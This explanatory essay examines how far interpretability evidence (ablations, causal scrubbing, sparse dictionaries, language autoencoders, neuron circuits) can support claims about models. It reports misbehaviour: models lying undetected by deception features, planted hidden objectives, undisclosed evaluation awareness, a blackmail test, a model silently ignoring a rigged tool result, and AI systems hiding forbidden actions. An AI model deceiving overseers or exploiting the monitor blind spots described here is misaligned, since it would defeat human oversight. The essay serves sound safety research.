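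Interventions can also reveal differences between networks that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All of them were always right. The study replaced every possible set of hidden units with values from another input and looked for the smallest set that transferred the stored answer more than 90 per cent of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Large dictionaries have too many features to test every combination in this way.

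A circuit in a language model can pass an ablation test without being specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating the components shared by a task's examples reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size. But circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers, so the test had mostly identified parts that many tasks need. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also notes that different but equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit.

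### A map flexible enough to fit anything

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher matches each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, then replaces that part with its value from another input. For example, if the algorithm finds the state a city is in and then that state's capital, replacing the state in a question about Dallas with the state from a question about Oakland should make the network answer "Sacramento". The score is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

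The mapping between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations can be simple, such as one direction per variable, or a complicated nonlinear function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any network perfectly if this function is unrestricted. Roughly, this is because each input produces a distinct activation, so a flexible enough function can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and produce an edited activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. In experiments, learned functions scored nearly perfectly even on networks with random weights. They also worked on inputs outside their training data, so testing on new inputs would not have exposed the problem.

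The paper recommends allowing only linear functions when there is good reason to think that the network represents a variable as a direction. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh the accuracy of the match against its complexity.

Sparse dictionaries largely avoid the extreme version of this problem, because each feature writes along one fixed direction and has a simple encoder. Researchers regain some flexibility when they choose among millions of features, merge them by hand and try several intervention strengths. Fixing these choices before the test, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their feature groups in the Dallas experiments, removes much of that flexibility.

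### Tests on which the rivals disagree

To decide between two explanations, a researcher needs a test for which the explanations make different predictions. The table gives the predictions for a feature that might represent backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another) or might only detect the word "wait".

| Test | If it represents backtracking | If it detects "wait" |
|---|---|---|
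| Compare reasoning with web text | More active on reasoning | More active on reasoning |
| Steer upwards | Model reconsiders more often | Model writes "wait" and may reconsider |
| Paraphrase the backtracking without "wait" | Still active | Inactive |
| Put "wait" into a recipe | Inactive | Active |

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applied the last two kinds of test to features for five types of relation, including backtracking, planning and causal explanation. The researchers fixed the features and activation thresholds before testing them on new passages and rewritten controls. After the researchers removed the verbal cues, a feature from an SAE trained on whole chunks of text still detected backtracking in 66 per cent of passages, compared with less than 5 per cent for SAEs trained on single tokens. These results support Ma and colleagues' finding for the kind of dictionary they tested, but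 suggest that the problem may come partly from describing one token at a time.

Researchers can also distinguish rival explanations by predicting what an edit should leave unchanged. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses an Anthropic experiment on a Claude model that was reading a Spanish passage. Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with one of "French". They had found these representations without a sparse dictionary, by measuring how activations influence the model's later words. When asked, the model said that the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. If the edit had merely made French words more likely, the continuation should have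 changed too.

Claims about what a model believes need tests that can separate competing explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to study whether Claude represents that it is being tested, and their measure changed as expected when they made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. Applying the measure to ordinary requests in a benchmark's format, and to evaluations without that format, could help separate these explanations.

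Sometimes a control changes two things at once. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies how models explain their own answers after reading a hint that names a wrong option. In the control, the hint names a different wrong option but the model has to explain the same answer, so the control also changes whether the hint agrees with the answer. The researchers recognise this and don't claim that their effects depend on the particular option named. Comparing two hints that both contradict the answer would change the option while keeping the disagreement fixed.

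## Claims that successful interventions cannot settle

Suppose an intervention worked for the predicted reason, through a route the model normally uses, and further tests ruled out rival explanations. This would show that one path in the model contributed to one answer, but not whether other paths also contributed, whether the path works on other prompts, or whether the model was also doing something nobody tested for. Choosing which experiments to run and report can also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

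### Other paths to the same answer

Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden objective and had learned the supposed preferences of reward models. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the hidden objective produced the first answer, because the path from those features was quite weak in the graph. Features for other aspects of recipes, such as herbs, promoted "chocolate" more strongly and didn't depend on the bias features. The researchers think training also gave the model a simple habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes.

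Removing a weak path can change a model's answer when the top candidates are close. If "chocolate" leads "vegetables" by 1 logit, removing a path that adds 1.5 logits to that lead changes the answer, even if other paths add 6. The experiment shows that the path mattered, but not that it contributed most of the support for "chocolate".

Lindsey and colleagues found several paths at work on almost every prompt they investigated, but their simplified diagrams show only the most interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of an answer such diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts.

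Automatic searches for circuits can miss paths too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) examines parts of a network that work like an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Corrupting only one input leaves the output unchanged, so a method that tests each input separately discards both. A method that removes parts one after another discards whichever input it tests first and keeps the second, so the circuit depends on the order of the search. When the researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds, the results varied. Adding the opposite test, which starts from a corrupted run and restores one part at a time, made the results more consistent. This test finds both inputs because restoring either one brings back the output.

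Testing every combination of parts is rarely feasible. A pruned graph with 55 nodes has 1,485 pairs and 26,235 triples, not counting combinations that include nodes removed by pruning.

### Other prompts

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate on other prompts but can't guarantee it.

A few successful interventions are weak evidence of how common a mechanism is. If researchers find the mechanism on one randomly chosen prompt, they can rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that it operates on fewer than 5 per cent of such prompts. If they find it on 20 out of 20 randomly chosen prompts, it could still be missing from up to 14 per cent. A prompt chosen because its graph was easy to read supports even less. The test of planned rhymes on a random sample of 25 poems comes closer to what a general claim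 needs, because failures counted against the claim.

Features can also play different roles on different prompts. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its legal meaning made little difference to the question about the state capital, but it might matter in a question about Texan courts. The group could therefore behave as expected on the first question but differently on the second.

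Conversely, feature splitting can hide a mechanism that two prompts share, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generality they detect as a lower bound.

### When no deception feature is active

If a developer checks a model's answer and finds no active feature with a deception label, the model may still have lied. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested this kind of check with the Gemma Scope SAEs, using examples from the game in which a model could win by lying. In their preliminary results, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples where the model lied. Of the features they had expected to respond, only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

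The check works only if the dictionary contains a feature for this kind of deception, the feature has the right label, it is active in this case, and the researcher looks at the right layer and token. If each condition held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the check would catch only 41 per cent of lies. The first condition can fail even for ordinary knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in a dictionary of 34 million features.

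Steering with a deception feature tests what the feature does when it is active, but not whether it would be active if the model lied. Unless it would be, its inactivity is not evidence that the model is honest. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, similarly distinguishes the probability that a feature is relevant when it is active from the probability that an SAE has found a feature that matters.

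The dictionary may still hold the relevant information in features with other labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues also gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared its SAE activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups separated clearly, but the most distinctive features concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may have responded only to what the texts were about. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), classifiers using SAE features from Gemma 2 27B detected deception about as well as classifiers using the original activations, though usually slightly worse. Training a classifier on known lies is therefore a better check than searching feature labels.

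Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem, this would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. A clean result would be stronger evidence if researchers knew how often the method catches real cases. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive and wants a clean result to lower this to 1 per cent. If the method never gives false alarms, it has to catch at least 91 per cent of deceptive models. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would have to test the method on 32 known cases without a miss.

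The known cases would also have to resemble the deception that worries the auditor. A model that researchers have instructed to lie may be easier to catch than one that lies without instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has sketched how developers might argue that a system is safe. In that sketch, developers who rely on interpretability to detect misalignment need a red team to try to defeat the method, or other evidence that the method is accurate.

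### Choosing prompts, feature groups and layers

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with selection. A brain scan records activity at around 100,000 locations, and researchers often select the locations that respond to an experiment for further analysis. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two biases that can result. Researchers may report only some of their accurate results, or the selection may distort the results themselves. The distortion happens when researchers use the same data to choose locations and to test them, which the paper calls "double dipping".

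The researchers demonstrated this with brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects in two different ways. They first selected locations using all the data, then trained a classifier on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected locations using only the training half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy remained at about 75 per cent for the kind of object but fell to chance for the kind of judgement, so only the finding about objects was real.

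Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis of this kind. Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the distorted result and some distortions are small.

The choice of prompts in work on attribution graphs mainly creates the first bias, since Lindsey and colleagues published successes from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave them satisfying insight. They tried to choose their case studies before running validation experiments, so they were not simply picking the cases in which the experiments worked. They defend case studies by comparing their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible.

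They also fixed their feature groups before the interventions, which avoids double dipping at that step. Ameisen and colleagues group features because one feature often contributes only part of a mechanism. In the acronym example, the group that promotes a "D" has six features, but the group that promotes an "A" in second position has only one. Suppressing that feature at −1 times its normal value barely changed the answer, but suppressing it at −5 times changed it. A successful test of a group doesn't show that every member matters, because one or two features may cause the whole effect. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically, which would at least let other researchers reproduce the groups.

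The choice of layer carries a greater risk of the second bias. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues tried ending the edit at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect on the answer. The CLT for their research model has 17 layers. Suppose that an irrelevant edit has a 5 per cent chance of producing a convincing effect at any one layer, and that the layers are independent. The chance of a convincing effect at one or more of them is

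$$1-(1-0.05)^{17}\approx 0.58$$

Ameisen and colleagues did not run significance tests, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of their error rate. The layers also aren't independent. An edit ending at layer 9 makes most of the same changes as one ending at layer 10, so the two will usually have similar effects. If the 17 layers behaved like four independent ones, the chance would be 19 per cent, and if they all gave the same result, it would be 5 per cent.

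Researchers could account for the search with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an effect would have to pass at 0.29 per cent instead of 5 per cent. This is stricter than necessary when the layers are similar. Alternatively, they could choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect at that layer on another set. They would then run only one test on the second set, and choosing the best layer would no longer inflate the measured effect.

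Another remedy is to edit 20 random groups of features as controls, using the same search and taking the best layer for each. If the real group were no different from the random ones, its best effect would exceed all 20 of the controls' best effects with a probability of 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. This test accounts for the similarity between layers because the controls go through the same search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends tests of this general kind.

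The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of locations tested. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Without a correction, several directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. A correction would remove such correlations, but not everything that looks meaningful in a random network. Probes, for example, can recover information from random activations, so the paper also recommends comparing results with those from a randomised network. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, from these requirements.

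Selecting the best layer weakens the evidence less when the prediction is specific. If each of 17 independent attempts had a 1 in 50 chance of producing the right state capital, at least one would succeed 29 per cent of the time. Three different swaps, each with 17 such attempts, would all succeed only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

Ameisen and colleagues varied the layer at which an edit ends because an edit that ends too early leaves out part of a CLT feature's contribution, and one that ends too late holds fixed the layers that should react to it. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through features at layer 13 and beyond. According to the graph, then, the effect of suppressing them should level off before layer 13 and shrink as the edit extends to later layers. Comparing the whole curve with this prediction is a better test than reporting only the largest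 effect.

They also describe their validation as "very coarse", because they usually edit several features at once, check only the direction of the effects and select the best layer. Ideally, they write, a graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. Their ablation tests on 20 prompts came closer to this standard by covering every feature in each graph. *DifFRACT* similarly compared the graphs with the original image model for all 86 targets in its experiments, instead of only the most convincing ones.

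### When errors cancel out

A false hypothesis can also pass an intervention test because the test averages over many inputs. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about which information each part of a model uses. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should not change the model's average error.

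Researchers tested causal scrubbing on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. In one test, the task was to output 1 if exactly one of two input bits was 1, and 0 otherwise. The program did this badly because it always returned the first bit. The false hypothesis was that it returned the second, so causal scrubbing kept the second bit and replaced the first with a random one.

| Input | Correct answer | Program's answer | Error before swaps | Average error after swaps |
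|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps made the program worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so its average error stayed the same and the false hypothesis passed.

The same thing happened with a program that performed better than chance. It added up a list of numbers ending in 1 or −1, but its total was always 2 too high. The false hypothesis was that the last number didn't matter. Randomly replacing that number with 1 or −1 left the error at 2 in half of the cases, reduced it to 0 in a quarter and raised it to 4 in a quarter, so the average was still 2.

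Cancellation can occur only if the model already makes errors, because a perfect model can't improve on any input. Language models almost never predict text perfectly, so the problem could arise with them too. Comparing the error on each input before and after the swaps would have exposed both false hypotheses. Another option is to look for the permitted swap that worsens the model's predictions most.

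Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong hypothesis when no effects cancel out. In one example, a program checked whether 1/*a* is less than 1/*b*, and the hypothesis was that it checked whether *a* is greater than *b*. The test used only whole numbers from 1 to 9, for which the two checks always agree, so causal scrubbing accepted the hypothesis. The checks disagree when *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, because 1 is greater than −1 but 1/1 is not less than 1/−1.

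## Evidence that does not pass through the dictionary

Interventions along a dictionary's directions depend on its choice of directions, and often on its labels and groupings too. Researchers can confirm some other findings without the dictionary. Smith and colleagues found a small example while preparing their test of harmful requests. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the researchers used SAE features to discover that the two also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended with a bracket. A classifier could have learned to detect brackets instead of harmful intent. Anyone can confirm the difference by counting brackets, and the researchers removed it before running their experiments. They think they could have found it without SAEs, given more time.

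Other checks have this independence to varying degrees.

| Check | Dictionary faults it avoids | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new prompts | Reconstruction error, misaligned directions, wrong labels | Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour |
| Find a cause in the training data | The same faults | The data may fit the behaviour without having caused it |
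| Recover the mechanism from neurons or probes | Reconstruction error, structure added by dictionary training | Labels, attribution and interventions can still mislead |
| Test the tool on a model with a known mechanism | Reliance on the tool's own quality scores | Natural mechanisms may be harder to find than planted ones |

None of these checks makes up for a feature that the dictionary lacks.

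### Descriptions in English instead of features

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in their auditing game. These have no dictionary, so they avoid feature splitting and absorption, but like sparse dictionaries, they learn by reconstructing activations.

Each one consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it in a few short passages. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. It uses the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map with a constant added. If **h** is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error

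$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

where **h̄** is the mean activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the mean.

Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense because they have never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activations and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the lists, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the two together, the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning that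 rewarded smaller reconstruction errors. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

The objective doesn't require a description to be readable or true. The first training stage and a penalty for drifting from its writing style keep the text in ordinary English. In early experiments without the first stage, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

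Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can show only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words to which an activation responds, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. If the second half instead claimed that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish the two accounts, because they predict different changes in the model's behaviour.

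Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that claims help reconstruction by being close to the right topic, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest. All the claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's own processing.

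An SAE's reconstruction error is equally weak evidence about whether its labels are right. The verbalizer carries a further risk because it is a complete language model and can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE's encoder is too simple to do much of this. The verbalizer's rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. For example, on a passage about Korean history, it mentioned a historical source that did not appear in the passage.

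Its developers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes rather than relying on individual details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens deserve more trust, and readers can check statements about the text against the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing these with other methods, even if those require more resources.

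### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the trigger. The descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The second result concerns the model's behaviour, so anyone with access to the model could test it without an autoencoder.

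The researchers then examined five conversations that had each switched to a different language. In all of them, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. According to the descriptions, the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English.

This suggested that some training examples might be faulty, pairing a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

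The discovery would stand even if every description were wrong, because people can read the faulty examples themselves. These examples also explain the behaviour well, since a model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English prompts in another language. A stricter test would be to remove the pairs, train the model again and see whether it stopped switching languages. Researchers could also check whether the model switched most often to the languages that were most common in the faulty pairs.

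The data do not confirm the account of what the model represents. Training on these pairs might have taught it to infer the user's native language, or only to associate traces of translation with answers in a certain language. Both explanations fit the faulty examples and the Russian replies. Developers can fix the problem without knowing which is right.

In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. The graph relies on a dictionary, but it still provides some corroboration because the two methods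 have different weaknesses. However, both read activations from the same model, so they could miss the same part of its computation.

### When there is nothing independent to check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested but did not mention it in its output. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. It declined an opportunity to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

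To measure this more systematically, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's side of each conversation and described the activation at each one. They counted a conversation as "aware" if a language model classified any of the 50 descriptions as referring to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of conversations were "aware". In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

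The 5 per cent threshold came from 50 ordinary coding conversations, of which the method flagged two. Both turned out to be about designing evaluations. But a sample of 50 is small, and two cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. Using 50 tokens also magnifies rare errors. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, independently, it would flag

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

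of conversations. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing conditions than to estimating how often the model recognises a test, and the researchers make the same recommendation.

Some of the examples support Šekrst and Geld's objection that the measure may reflect benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. The researchers counted "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as signs of awareness. Both refer to well-known benchmarks, so a model might recognise the question style without representing that anyone is testing it now.

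The researchers also steered the model towards and away from recognising a test, and the measure changed as expected. This answers part of the objection, because the steering direction came from comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't, and formatting can't explain that difference. But the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one that the autoencoder reads, so the descriptions may partly reflect the added direction. Tests of direct effects between dictionary features have a similar weakness.

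Šekrst and Geld note that researchers can check hypotheses about ordinary behaviour by steering or by searching the training data, but nobody has an independent record of whether a deployed model has a hidden goal. Independent evidence is therefore hardest to get where sparse decompositions seem most useful. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting what a description identifies separately from any claim about what the activation does, and marking that claim as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They also want developers to report how often checkable claims are false, and to treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims nobody can check.

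Some of the missing evidence comes from models in which researchers planted a mechanism. In the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective, descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer sometimes mentioned the invented Oxford study. Descriptions from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual preferences but not the idea about reward models that connected them. Because the researchers knew the objective was there, they could recognise this as a failure to detect it. In an ordinary model, the same omission could have been mistaken for evidence that there was no such objective.

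### The same circuit in the model's own neurons

Neurons offer a more direct check on transcoder findings because they are parts of the original model and leave no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. It uses the faithfulness test from *Sparse Feature Circuits* and the reverse test, which removes the selected units to see whether the model loses its preference for the correct verb form.

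One earlier reason for preferring dictionaries depended on a poor comparison. Many studies had compared SAE features with the entries of an MLP's output vector, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

They closed most of the remaining gap with RelP, which estimates a neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. RelP calculates this rate with the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and part of each neuron's nonlinearity frozen. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which the researchers ran on the original model. SAE circuits of similar size did about as well.

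Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas analysis on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used RelP to find 257 influential neurons for the question, then chose 23 with particularly meaningful labels. These formed six groups like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state", where the top answer stayed the same. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

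This makes it less likely that the steps in the Dallas graph were an artifact of transcoder training. But the check is only partly independent, because the researchers already knew which six groups to look for, chose fewer than a tenth of the influential neurons by hand, and picked a steering strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4 times its normal activity. Llama is also a different model, so the result can't confirm how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the answer.

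Labels remain a problem. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, according to its automatic label, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Using neurons avoids artifacts of dictionary training but doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one concept.

The researchers varied the activity of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group from zero to twice its normal level on 50 questions about different cities. For most questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the name of the state. This is stronger evidence than the tests on one Dallas prompt because the researchers used a small range of activity and many more questions.

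Neuron circuits also overlap with transcoder circuits more than one might expect from such different methods. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features match single neurons. They report that, in attribution graphs from nearly every transcoder they tested, such features make up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in the last third of layers. Some agreement between the two kinds of circuit in those layers is therefore expected. It shows that these transcoder features correspond to something in the model, but it provides little evidence about the features that match no neuron.

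Two ways of ranking neurons can also share an error. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies 18 neurons behind a grammatical behaviour in a small Pythia model. Both RelP and integrated gradients, which averages a neuron's effect over many values between a baseline and its actual activity, ranked all 18 in their top 35. The two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. RelP had supplied the candidates for the circuit, so its agreement is unsurprising. Integrated gradients is a better check, but it also relies on gradients and could miss the same kinds of effect.

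A method that uses neither dictionary features nor neurons has confirmed part of the rhyme-planning result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described Claude's activation at the end of the first line of the carrot couplet in words, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, and turned the edited text back into an activation. When they replaced the original activation with this one, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning features, Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently ended the next line with "mouse". The same replacement failed in Opus 4.6, but adding only the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions worked about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that "mouse" might have become more likely just because it appeared in the edited description.

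Methods can agree without finding the same individual features. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained SAEs found different features but covered the same subspaces, or broader sets of directions. Researchers could therefore check whether a neuron circuit and a transcoder circuit change the same part of the activation, even if their units don't match. Probes also help find such directions, though a probe for a concept may combine several things that the model represents separately.

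### Using the tools now or waiting for better ones

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into better decompositions while these checks remain limited. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now picks problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and give quick feedback.

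Smith and colleagues had explained part of the reasoning earlier that year, after SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They argued that if SAEs will one day make ambitious goals possible, they should already let researchers do something that simpler methods can't. The team still considers SAEs useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and would resume developing them if someone made real progress on their main faults.

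Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in December 2025, arguing that understanding a mechanism can distinguish between explanations that fit the same outward behavior, such as that a model is well-behaved or that it is only pretending to be. He also expected knowledge of why a method works to carry over better to future models, which may differ greatly from current ones. Gao and colleagues have trained language models whose weights are mostly zero, so that their circuits are simpler. This reduces the need for a dictionary, but the resulting models differ from the ones people use.

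Some limits of natural language autoencoders are also reasons to keep studying mechanisms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with an implanted backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, may be unable to put the trigger into words even when mechanistic methods can detect it. The autoencoders' descriptions also don't show which algorithm a model uses or how its representations combine across layers.

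Arora and colleagues think researchers should get as much as possible from neurons before adding learned dictionaries, and should compare every new dictionary method with neurons. Using neurons avoids training a dictionary, but they acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Anthropic's interpretability team, whose long-term aim had been to understand neural networks fully, has also shifted its focus to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need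 to find out why. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses such tools in monitoring. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

These positions conflict less when the task is to find the cause of a known fault than when it is to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose a tool's hypotheses about faulty training data are right one time in five, and each takes a day to check. Finding a cause then takes five days on average, or two with a tool that is right half the time. Waiting for the better tool makes little sense if the imperfect one is faster than searching without a lead.

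When a deployed model is monitored for deception, nobody may be able to check an individual alarm or notice a missed case. Developers can still use a monitor now if tests on known cases show that it catches enough of them and if other safeguards don't depend on it. Whether they also need a better decomposition depends on how well those test results predict its performance on deception that nobody planted, which is also the main uncertainty about relying on proxy tasks.
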